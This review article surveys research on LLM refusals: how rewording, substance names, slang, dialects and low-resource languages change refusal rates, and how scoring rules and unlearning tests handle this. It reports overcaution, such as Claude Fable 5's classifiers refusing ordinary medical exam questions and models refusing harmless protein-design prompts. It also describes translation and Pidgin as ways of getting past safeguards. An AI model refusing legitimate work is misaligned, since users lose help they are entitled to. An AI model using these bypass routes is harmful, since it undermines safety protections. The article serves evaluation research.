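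Rewording can also lead to refusals of harmless requests. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 250 harmless requests, 6% to 18% were answered in the original wording but refused in at least one other. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a set of harmless requests built to detect this kind of over-refusal, in which some of the rewordings change the register.

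### Four names for one substance

Rewriting a request in slang usually changes several words and the tone. In *onepot-Bench 0*, published in August 2026, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko changed only the name of a substance. They work at onepot AI, a company that automates laboratory chemistry. In one part of the benchmark, SynthRefusal, they asked models for help making 282 substances, of which 50 were harmless and the rest ranged from drugs banned in sport to chemical weapons.

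Each substance appears under its common name, its number in a standard chemical registry, and two notations that describe the structure of the molecule. Baking soda, for example, has the registry number 144-55-8. (For one substance, the researchers had no registry number.) They sorted the responses of 11 models into five groups:

- The model refuses without giving away anything relevant.
- It produces an answer.
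- It reveals some relevant chemistry before it refuses or a safety system cuts it off.
- It fails to identify the substance.
- It confidently answers about the wrong substance.

The refusal rate is the number of clean refusals divided by the total number of clean refusals and answers. It leaves out cases in which the model did not know what the name meant, which SORRY-Bench counts as refusals.

In an invented example, a model receives 100 questions that use familiar names for certain substances and 100 that use obscure names for the same substances. Under the familiar names, it refuses 60 and answers 40. Under the obscure names, it fails to identify the substance in 30, refuses 42 and answers 28. Its refusal rate is still 60% among the 70 questions in which it identifies the substance, so the drop from 60 refusals to 42 comes entirely from its failure to recognize some of the obscure names,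 not from a greater willingness to answer.

The results showed no universal ordering of the four forms by refusal rate. Wang and colleagues averaged the rates across models within each class of substance and compared the other forms with one of the structural notations. They highlight two rises, of about 15 and 8 percentage points, and a drop of about 7. For one model, refusal rates for controlled substances ranged from 53% to 86% depending on the form. These results fit neither the idea that technical names generally trigger refusals nor the idea that they generally avoid them.

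The averages may understate how much names matter to a typical model, because one model refused nearly every request and another refused almost none, so changing the name could hardly affect either. But the highlighted differences are among the largest of 18 comparisons (three forms in each of six classes), so they are probably inflated in the same way as GPT-5.5's worst style. With at most 50 substances in each class, the differences of 7 and 8 points are also much less certain than the one of 15. Raising reasoning effort from low to high had effects of similar size, increasing one model's refusals for controlled substances by about 14 points and reducing another's by about 7.

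Leaving out substances the model can't identify can distort a comparison, just as leaving out refused questions can. If a model recognizes only the best-known substances by registry number, and is also more likely to refuse requests about those, registry numbers will seem to raise its refusal rate even if the form of the name has no effect on its willingness to help. A refusal also doesn't prove recognition, since a model might refuse to help make any substance it can't identify.

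A higher refusal rate is an improvement only if the model still helps with harmless substances. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculate an "alignment index",

*A* = √(*c* × *q*),

where *c* is the share of harmless requests that the model answers and *q* is the share of controlled ones that it refuses. A model that refuses everything controlled but also 95% of what is harmless scores only √(0.05 × 1) = 0.22. The researchers calculated the index for just one of the structural notations. Doing so for all four forms would show whether a name that raises refusals helps a model to tell dangerous substances from harmless ones or simply makes it more suspicious of both.

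None of the four forms is slang or hobbyist vocabulary. The common name is closest to everyday language, but many common names of drugs and poisons are also standard textbook terms. SynthRefusal therefore mostly compares an ordinary technical name with codes that chemists use in databases. It also does not test whether the answers are correct, and Wang and colleagues warn that the chemistry in them is unverified. The benchmark can separate whether a model recognizes a chemical from whether it is willing to answer, but it cannot show whether the model knows more when given one name than when given another.

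## Refusals of harmless scientific questions

If technical words alone make a model refuse, a test written in technical prose will understate what the model knows, even when every question is harmless. For example, a model might explain why baking soda makes a cake rise but refuse to answer the same question about sodium hydrogencarbonate. Researchers call this over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Several recent models often over-refuse in biology and medicine, but it is harder to tell whether the vocabulary or the subject is the cause, since the two usually change together.

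### Claude Fable 5 on medical tests

The clearest case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) compares it with GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models on eight sets of questions, including medical exams, rare-disease cases and questions about X-rays and tissue slides. Each model got one attempt per question. The researchers marked the answers against a fixed key and recorded refusals separately.

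Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions across six of the eight tests, while the other models rarely refused. (The paper's discussion gives the number of tests as five, but its results list six.) The rate ranged from 8.0% on specialist exam questions with images to 99.4% on RareBench, where the task is to name the ten most likely diagnoses from a list of symptoms. The table shows three of the text-only tests. MedQA uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, PubMedQA uses questions about abstracts of research papers, and MedXpertQA covers specialist exams.

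| Test | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5 score, refusals count as wrong | Fable 5 score, refused questions left out | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 94.3% to 96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 71.7% to 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA, text | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 50.5% to 54.6% |

Fable 5 comes last on MedQA and PubMedQA, behind its own predecessors, when refusals are counted as wrong, but first on all three tests when the refused questions are left out. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that refusals are the main limit on the model's usefulness in medicine, and its low scores on MedQA and PubMedQA do seem to come mostly from refusals.

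The further claim that Fable 5 is at least as accurate as the other models when it answers is less secure, because it compares Fable 5's score on the questions it answered with the other models' scores on all the questions. On MedQA, Fable 5 missed 258 of the 1,273 questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 wrongly. All three other models got 215 of those 258 right, so GPT-5 must have answered at least 215 − 36 = 179 of the refused questions correctly. GPT-5 got about 1,222 questions right overall, so it scored between 95.1% and 99.2% on the 1,051 questions that Fable 5 answered. Fable 5 scored 96.6% on those questions, which could be better or worse than GPT-5's score. Most of the refused questions weren't especially hard, since all three other models got at least 179 of the 222 right.

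### Which questions it refused

On MedQA, 92.3% of the questions that Fable 5 refused came from Step 1, the part of the licensing exam that covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the questions it answered. These shares imply that the model refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest. The specialist exam with images has its own category for basic science, and the figures there imply similar refusal rates, about 29% for basic science and 4% for the rest. Many of the refused image questions described a patient but asked about a mechanism, such as how a drug acts on a receptor or how electrical signals travel through the heart.

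RareBench doesn't follow this pattern, because Fable 5 refused practically everything in it. The researchers sent the 1,115 refused cases again with a simpler prompt. They removed the instruction to act as a clinical decision support system and the mention of rare diseases, and they called the symptoms "clinical features" instead of "phenotype features". Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them, or 90.7%.

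The cases come from four collections, and the refusal rate varied with the kind of disease. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of the cases from the largest collection. Nearly all the refused cases that the researchers read from that collection were severe inherited metabolic disorders of childhood, such as phenylketonuria. It refused only 48.8% of the cases from another collection, and almost all the cases it answered there were autoimmune and rheumatic diseases of adults, such as lupus. The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but the refusals in the four collections add up to exactly 1,011, so the rates almost certainly come from the simpler prompt.

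Some results fit neither pattern. One collection contained three cases of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and Fable 5 answered two and refused the third. It also refused 41.5% of the questions in PathVQA, a set of questions about tissue slides. The refused questions ranged from ones about disease processes to requests to describe what the slide showed. Fable 5 had only one attempt at each question, so some of this irregularity may be random variation.

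### Subject or vocabulary

The subject of a question explains most of these refusals better than its vocabulary does. The refusals almost certainly came from classifiers, separate AI systems that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained that the company had deliberately launched the model with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic expected many false alarms and accepted them to release the model sooner for other uses. This fits the difference between Step 1 and the rest of the exam, since a question about antibody structure is plainly biology and one about managing a patient is mostly medicine. Before this explanation appeared, Okonkwo and colleagues had doubted that the classifiers could be responsible, because the refused questions were so far from the dangerous uses they were supposed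 to catch.

An unsigned test from June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, supports the same explanation. It used 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifiers blocked all 15 questions in high school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Econometrics has at least as much jargon as high school biology, so technical language in general can't be the trigger. One blocked biology question, about giraffes and natural selection, used words that most schoolchildren would know. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to establish that the classifiers block biology more often than virology, but the difference between biology and econometrics is far too large to be chance.

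Wording may still matter for questions close to a blocked subject. The simpler RareBench prompt got answers to 42 of the 82 cases in the collection with the autoimmune diseases, but to only 2 of the 624 in the collection with the metabolic disorders. But Okonkwo and colleagues didn't send the original prompt a second time, so some of those answers might have come without the change in wording. Subject and vocabulary are also hard to separate in these cases, since the symptom lists for metabolic disorders tend to name chemicals in the blood or urine. Asking the same biology questions in both textbook and everyday terms would be a better check, but none of these studies did so.

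The July figures are out of date. In Anthropic's own testing, its products diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model after the August update. The company said that ordinary questions about health and education would benefit most, while virology, toxicology and molecular design would stay blocked. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the announcement of a later version, says that safeguards still send many flagged biology queries to less capable models. Exam questions like those in MedQA should therefore trigger the classifiers much less often now. Tests of dangerous knowledge will still trigger them, and if subject is the main trigger, rewording the questions in plainer language won't help much.

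### Refusal rates and the ability to tell requests apart

SynthRefusal's alignment index is higher for models that refuse dangerous requests but still answer harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar ability in May 2026 by giving 19 models 141 research prompts about protein design. The prompts form 47 groups of three, each with the same task applied to a harmless human protein, a borderline one and one in the highest risk category. Each model received every prompt five times, and for most models a panel of three other models judged whether each response was a refusal.

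The researchers measured how well each model told the prompts apart with a statistic called Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of highest-risk prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused.

A model scores 1 if it refuses every highest-risk prompt and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often, including when it refuses everything or nothing. The table lists six of the 19 models in order of overall refusal rate.

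| Model | All prompts refused | Harmless refused | Highest-risk refused | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

This is why Weidener and colleagues say that refusal rate ranks models incorrectly. Kimi K2.6 has the highest rate but barely distinguishes a harmless protein from a dangerous one. Grok 4.20 has the best *J* but ranks seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts as Opus 4.6. Both versions refused all of the highest-risk prompts, so the extra refusals fell mostly on legitimate work. However, 13 of the 19 models refused no more than 6% of the harmless prompts.

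One weakness of *J* is that it counts every refusal of a highest-risk prompt as correct, although those prompts have a legitimate research purpose and experts might want a model to help with some of them. The researchers also wrote 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse. If these replace the highest-risk prompts in the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92, because it refuses almost all of the 15 prompts but few of the more ambiguous highest-risk ones. Grok 4.20 stays first and Kimi K2.6 stays near the bottom, so the main criticism of refusal rates still holds, but much of the ranking between them changes.

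RefusalBench shows little about the effect of vocabulary, since it has no plain-language versions of its prompts. The task made a large difference, though, even when the protein was harmless. Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues think the models, or the filters around them, respond to how directly someone could use the result, and not just to alarming keywords. That seems likely, but the prompts for different tasks also use different words, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out keywords as the explanation without testing paraphrases. SORRY-Bench and SynthRefusal vary the wording, but mostly for requests that a developer might want a model to decline.

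The Anthropic results also look more like the work of a filter than of a model assessing each case. The judges attributed 99.8% of the refusals to safety policy. On a subset of the prompts, changing the general instructions before the question moved the overall refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. Much of the larger movement came from an instruction to refuse when in doubt. The researchers therefore describe their results as properties of the service a customer reaches, which may include filters, and not of the model alone.

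### Changing a single word

In November 2026, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita tested the effect of vocabulary more directly in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They took harmless prompts that small open models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym. Refusals fell in all eight models, by 3 to 28 percentage points. As a control, they replaced a word they expected to have no influence, which changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points.

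The requests meant the same thing before and after the change, so vocabulary can cause over-refusal by itself. But these prompts came from a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, and the models had already refused them. Changing a word in an ordinary exam question would probably affect refusals much less. The synonyms also weren't chosen for how technical they were, so the result doesn't show whether technical or informal wording causes more refusals.

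This is consistent with the explanation for Fable 5. The small models' refusals came from the models themselves, while Fable 5's came from separate classifiers that Anthropic had set to block a whole subject, so individual words would matter little.

Zhang and colleagues advise that safety evaluations control vocabulary, because a benchmark's refusal rate depends partly on the words in its prompts. The advice is just as useful for tests of knowledge. Two tests of the same facts can give different scores because one uses more of the words that tend to make a particular model refuse. Testers could estimate the size of this effect by rewording a sample of the questions.

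### How testers score a refusal

How testers handle refusals determines whether such a difference appears in the published score. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, usually scores a refusal as zero. According to *Fallbacks*, a page of the software's documentation, this zero is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Testers can instead have the software report an error or pass the question to a fallback model, a second model that answers when the first one's classifiers trigger a refusal.

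Fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that programmers who connect to the model directly have to request it. Okonkwo and colleagues expected Claude Opus 4.8 to take over refused questions, but it took over none of the 1,945, probably because they had not requested fallback.

An invented example compares using a fallback model with the other ways of scoring refusals. A test has 100 harmless questions, 60 easy and 40 hard. If the model had to answer all of them, it would get 57 easy ones and 28 hard ones right, in either technical or plain wording. It never refuses an easy question, but it refuses 30 hard ones in technical wording and 10 in plain wording. It correctly answers 70% of the hard questions it doesn't refuse, so it gets 57 + 7 = 64 questions right in technical wording and 57 + 21 = 78 in plain wording. A weaker fallback model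 would get 60% of the refused questions right.

| Scoring rule | Technical wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as wrong | 64/100 = 64% | 78/100 = 78% |
| Refused questions left out | 64/70 = 91% | 78/90 = 87% |
| Fallback model answers refused questions | (64 + 18)/100 = 82% | (78 + 6)/100 = 84% |
| Model has to answer everything | 85% | 85% |

The model knows the same amount in both wordings. Counting refusals as wrong makes plain wording look 14 points better. Leaving them out makes technical wording look better, because the model refused most of the hard questions in that wording. Using the fallback model brings both scores close to the true figure, but 18 of the 82 correct answers in technical wording come from the fallback, and a stronger or weaker one would change the result. If the 10 questions refused in plain wording are among the 30 refused in technical wording,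 the model answered 70 questions in both wordings, and comparing only those gives 64 correct answers in each, which correctly shows no difference.

Refusals have changed real scores even more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of results for Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% with Opus 4.8 as a fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. The same change lowered its score on the company's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average over many subjects can hide a large drop in one of them.

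Vals AI also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions it was asked. On a test of such questions, a score with fallback would mostly measure Opus 4.8, and a score that counted refusals as failures would be close to zero however much Fable 5 knew.

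## Evidence from other languages and dialects

SORRY-Bench counts a misunderstood request as a refusal, and studies of slang rarely check how often that happens. Researchers who test models in other languages have the same problem on a larger scale, and several measured it in 2026.

### How far translation resembles slang

Translating a request into another language, like putting it into slang, changes the words but keeps the meaning. If a model refuses a request in English but carries it out in Swahili, the topic alone can't explain the difference.

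Translation changes much more than vocabulary. Swahili has a different grammar from English, Hindi also has a different script, and models learn from far less text in either language than in English. Someone who asks why a "nifty fifty" takes blurry pictures still uses English grammar and mostly standard words. Translation therefore probably affects models' answers more than slang does, so results from translated questions are better evidence of which errors slang can cause than of how often it causes them.

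Dialects fall somewhere in between. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) describes differences in vocabulary, spelling and grammar between written dialects of English. Someone from Ireland might write "organise the hot press" where an American would write "organize the linen closet". Even leading models identified the dialect of a conversation only about 70% of the time, though a model can understand "hot press" without knowing where the speaker comes from.

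According to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), researchers found in 2023 that translating harmful requests into languages with little training text could get past GPT-4's safeguards, which suggested that safety training in English transferred poorly. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most text on the web and 43.9% in the six with the least, such as Swahili and Yoruba. The gap ranged from 24 points for Gemma 2 9B to 57 for Qwen2.5 7B.

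Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models failed to refuse because they could not detect that the requests were harmful. They compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages and derived a score that separates the two. The score still separated them fairly well in the other languages, even where the models seldom refused, but harmful requests scored lower than in high-resource languages. The models apparently detected the difference too weakly to trigger a refusal. This doesn't rule out partial incomprehension, because a model could detect that a request is harmful without understanding exactly what the user wants.

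The gap may be smaller in other models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human judgments, reports that safeguards in other languages tend to be only slightly weaker than those in English.

### Separating refusal from incomprehension

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) looked at why some answers to harmful requests contain nothing harmful. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page. Each model decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote an answer, which GPT-4o scored for harmfulness. The researchers varied the languages of the request, the page and the answer separately.

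In one part of the study, the request was in English, but the page was in Chinese or Hindi and the model had to answer in the page's language. An automated audit sorted 200 of the answers that GPT-4o had scored as non-harmful, drawn from four small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
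| Genuine refusal | 80 | 40.0% |
| Deflection, citing trouble with the language | 35 | 17.5% |
| No usable answer | 68 | 34.0% |
| Partly or fully harmful after all | 17 | 8.5% |

Deflections and failures together make up 51.5%, more than the genuine refusals. Some of the failures were vague, generic answers, which a model might also give to avoid helping. If these don't count as failures, the combined share drops to 34.5%.

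In the larger models, two open ones with 27 to 31 billion parameters and four commercial ones, genuine refusals made up 71% to 79% of the non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi. The difference between small and larger models was even greater in Igbo and Swahili, where the share was 17.9% for the small models and 70% to 91% for the larger ones.

Because the requests in this part were in English, the failures came from reading the page or writing the answer. Another part of the study, which translated the request and left the page in English, is closer to the case of slang. All ten models fetched the page more often when the request was not in English, on average 67.4% of the time, compared with 46.9% for English requests. When requests changed from English to Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, the share of harmful answers rose from 46.5% to 60.7% in the commercial models but fell from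 64.3% to 52.7% in the small ones.

The small models seem to have given fewer harmful answers in these four languages because they understood fewer requests, not because they refused more. Their estimated refusals stayed near 25% of all answers, while answers that failed to do the task rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In a separate test, the small models could state the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the translated ones, depending on the language. Excluding requests about copyrighted text, the rate of harmful answers held roughly steady on the requests the small models understood (67.9% in English and 71.0% in translation) and fell from 63.8% to 53.7% on those they did not.

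More than half the answers to misunderstood requests were still harmful, probably because the English page contained the harmful material and a model could repeat it without understanding the request. Misunderstanding a request might prevent more harmful answers when a model has no such page to copy from.

The audit is the weakest part of the study because no human checked its categories. The groups of models also differ in much more than size, including who trained them and how. The estimates of harm are somewhat more reliable, since native speakers agreed with GPT-4o on 81% of sampled Chinese answers and 78% of sampled Hindi ones.

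### Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) put 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers did all the scoring, judging separately whether each answer in a sample of 2,160 was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. Pidgin is a closer parallel to slang than Yoruba because it shares much of its vocabulary with English. The table shows the results for three of the models.

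| Model | Language | Understood | Refused | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | English | 99% | 34% | 13% |
| | Pidgin | 87% | 27% | 28% |
| | Yoruba | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 82% | 21% | 34% |
| | Pidgin | 50% | 8% | 46% |
| | Yoruba | 8% | 0% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 98% | 69% | 13% |
| | Pidgin | 98% | 67% | 12% |
| | Yoruba | 92% | 55% | 6% |

Qwen3 gave harmful answers least often in Yoruba, but this doesn't show that it was safer, because it understood almost nothing in that language and hardly ever refused. It understood most of the Pidgin requests and gave harmful answers about twice as often as in English. Slang could have the same effect as Pidgin if it is familiar enough for a model to understand but different enough to weaken its refusals. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a clear counterexample, since it understood nearly everything in all three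 languages and gave harmful answers no more often in Pidgin or Yoruba than in English.

GPT-4o mini was scored as understanding only 50% of the English requests, but it also refused 47% of them. The judges probably marked many short refusals as showing no understanding, which would make the comprehension scores too low for models that refuse often. This can't explain Qwen3's result in Yoruba, where it refused almost nothing.

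### AfriGuard

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, October 2026) found the same problem in a broader test covering ten African languages. The researchers created scenarios set in particular African countries and wrote two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labels and translations. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged about 2,500 answers from each selected model, giving separate scores from 0 to 100 for how well the answers handled risk and for the quality of their language.

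| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

Azime and colleagues often saw what they call "incidental non-assistance", in which a model fails to help only because its answer is garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. They warn that refusal tests can overestimate safety if they ignore the quality of the language. Llama 3.1 8B would probably look much safer on a test that counted only harmful answers, because an unreadable answer can't help anyone do harm. GPT-5.6 Luna's top score calls for some caution, because the judge also comes from OpenAI and may favor a related model.

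Testers can avoid the problem by putting ambiguous answers in their own category. *IndicSafe* (2026) did this for ten models in 12 South Asian languages. Of 60,000 answers, 18.4% were refusals and 12.4% were ambiguous. Counting the ambiguous answers as refusals would have raised the refusal rate by two thirds.

### A protection that may fade

These studies suggest that some safe-looking answers to slang requests also come from models not understanding the slang, and that this accidental protection will fade as models improve. This is an inference, because none of the studies measured how well successive versions of a model understood slang.

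Poor understanding of slang could hide a model's greater willingness to help with harmful requests written in it. In an invented example, suppose a model understands every harmful request in standard English and helps with 12% of them. It understands only half of the slang versions but helps with 20% of those it understands. If it never gives a harmful answer to a request it doesn't understand, it gives harmful answers to 12% of the requests in standard English and 0.50 × 0.20 = 10% in slang, so it looks slightly safer in slang. If a later version understands 95% of the slang requests and is equally willing to help with those it understands, the rate in slang rises to 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%.

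This account would fit the 2024 SORRY-Bench results, in which GPT-4o had the largest rise with slang. Most of the protection may already be gone for common slang, because recent models usually define it correctly when it appears in a sentence.

Better comprehension doesn't have to make a model less safe, however. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an example in Pidgin, and some newer open models are similar in many more languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated variants of 200 harmful requests into dozens of languages and compared the rate of unsafe answers with the rate for the English originals. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 0.5% in English and 0.4% in translation. GPT-OSS-20B's rose from 0.0% to 0.4%, but it also refused 31.8% of similarly worded harmless requests, compared with 3.5% for Qwen3.5. (Both refusal rates may be too high, since human reviewers agreed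 that a request was harmless only 65% of the time.) Olmo 3.1 32B's rate of unsafe answers, by contrast, rose from 0.0% to 13.7%.

Llama 3.3 70B did better in translation, where 5.3% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 13.0% in English. Neuwinger and colleagues did not measure comprehension, but Anyanwu and colleagues' judges found that the same model understood only 31% of the Yoruba requests. Part of its apparent improvement could therefore come from misunderstanding the requests. Qwen3.5's very low rate of unsafe answers is harder to interpret without a similar check, though it is a good sign that the model answered most harmless requests instead of refusing them.

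### Singapore's local English

Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, mixes in words and grammar from Malay, Tamil and Chinese languages such as Hokkien. It is probably the best-studied case of local informal speech in AI safety, but much of the work concerns safety classifiers rather than the language models themselves.

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced RabakBench, a benchmark of 1,341 Singlish texts, based partly on comments from local forums, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The researchers tested whether 13 classifiers flagged the harmful texts. WildGuard's F1 score averaged 47.3 across the four languages, down from 86.1 on standard English benchmarks, mainly because it scored only 39.0 on Malay and 2.3 on Tamil. It scored 78.9 on Singlish, so the low average is not strong evidence that it fails on local speech. Other classifiers'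 Singlish scores ranged from 37.8 for Perspective API to 81.7 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

Even the high scores are less impressive than they look. Since 76.6% of the texts are harmful, a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 score of

2 × 0.766 × 1 / (0.766 + 1) = 0.87, or 87 out of 100,

while the best average among the 13 was 82.3. On the other hand, about a fifth of the Singlish texts came from a process designed to fool five particular classifiers, four of which were in the test, so those four probably do better on ordinary Singlish.

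Most classifiers also mistook a common Singlish exaggeration, which people use to express frustration, for a serious sign of self-harm. A classifier that doesn't understand slang can therefore block harmless text as well as miss harmful text, so its mistakes won't always make it look more permissive.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, report that dialect acts as a "jailbreak". They asked two models to complete harmless Wikipedia sentences on sensitive subjects. They gave the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, and also in standard English with the user stating a race or nationality. Only Gemma 3 12B ever declined. Of roughly 2,200 sentences in each version, it evaded the task 630 times when users said they were Black, 116 times in African American English, 95 times in standard English with no stated identity and 16 times in Singlish.

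The large drop therefore comes from comparing dialect with a stated identity. Compared with standard English, African American English made little difference and, if anything, slightly increased evasions. Singlish had a larger effect, but that result rests on one instruction. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were policy refusals. The rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt, which suggests that Gemma often misunderstood what it was meant to complete. The experiment is weak evidence that dialect gets around safety training.

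### Refusal training in several languages

If refusals transfer poorly to other languages, developers could train models on refusals in those languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested this in 12 European languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 that had lost their ability to refuse, and trained them on pairs of answers in which the refusal was always preferred. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers across the 12 languages after training on different sets.

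| Training languages | Examples | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training only in English is not enough. In the six lower-resource languages, the larger model's rate was 9.1% after English-only training and 0.8% after training in all 12 languages. But the 12-language set also had 12 times as many examples, and the larger model's results improved with each increase in the number of examples. More English data might have produced some of the same gain.

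The smaller model did slightly better with English-only training than with all 12 languages, but it answered in the user's language much less often, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A refusal in English still works, but a Slovak speaker who asks a harmless question could also get an answer in the wrong language.

The smaller model was also trained in separate runs on one language at a time, with about the same number of examples in each. After training in English, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.4% to 6.2% across the 12 languages. After training in Latvian, the rate was 8.1% in Latvian but 35.0% in English. Refusals also transferred better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Slang is much closer to standard English than Latvian is, so refusals learned in standard English should transfer to slang better than these figures might suggest.

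Training can also teach models to refuse requests that they previously failed to help with only by accident. After Azime and colleagues trained two small models on AfriGuard's examples, the models gave garbled, unhelpful answers in African languages less often and properly refused more often.

The source of the training text may matter as much as the language. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compares sources of training data for a safety classifier built for Singapore. Training on comments from local forums gave an average F1 score of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets and 81.5 for both together. The local comments outnumbered the public English texts by more than five to one in the final training set, so quantity may account for part of the difference. Adding machine translations into Malay and Tamil made the classifier worse, perhaps because the translations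 softened the harmful comments or got their meaning wrong. Developers who ask a model to rewrite refusal examples in slang could have the same problem.

Krasnodębska and colleagues generated harmful requests in ten styles, including youth slang and computing terms, but their main results average over all ten. Breaking the results down by style would show whether models trained to refuse such requests refuse them as reliably when they are in slang as when they are in technical wording, provided that someone also checked whether the models understood the slang.

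## Experiments on models trained to forget

Unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge from a model, not just teach the model to withhold it. Researchers test this by asking for the same facts in different words. If the model reveals a fact when the question is reworded, the training only hid that fact. Most of these tests change the language, format or grammar of a question. One study replaced technical terms with common words and got a higher score in one case, but the new wording probably recovered almost no knowledge.

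### How unlearning works

A developer starts with a forget set, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set of material that the model should still know. Further training then changes the model to minimize

forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set, the retain loss is low when it still does well on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between them. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the text in the forget set less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a more stable version of gradient ascent. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random pattern. Other methods train the model to respond with phrases such as "I don't know".

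Ideally, a model trained to forget would behave like one that had never seen the forget set. Retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive, so developers approximate this with further training. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) points out that such training may change how a model retrieves knowledge without eliminating it. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget how a "50 mm fixed-focal-length lens" focuses. If the model can't answer questions that use that name but can still explain why a "nifty fifty" focuses badly, it has retained the facts.

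Rewording a question can show that a model still has knowledge it was trained to forget, but can't show that the knowledge is gone, because an untried wording might still elicit it. A correct answer can also be a lucky guess or follow from clues in the question, so the tests need a baseline.

### Plain words in place of jargon

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and the gradient-ascent method LLMU on two small models, Zephyr 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used each method to remove knowledge of general biology, WMDP biology and WMDP computer security, for 12 cases in total. They then reworded the multiple-choice questions in many ways. In two versions they replaced technical jargon with common words, because they hypothesized that technical vocabulary makes an unlearned model refuse. The models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

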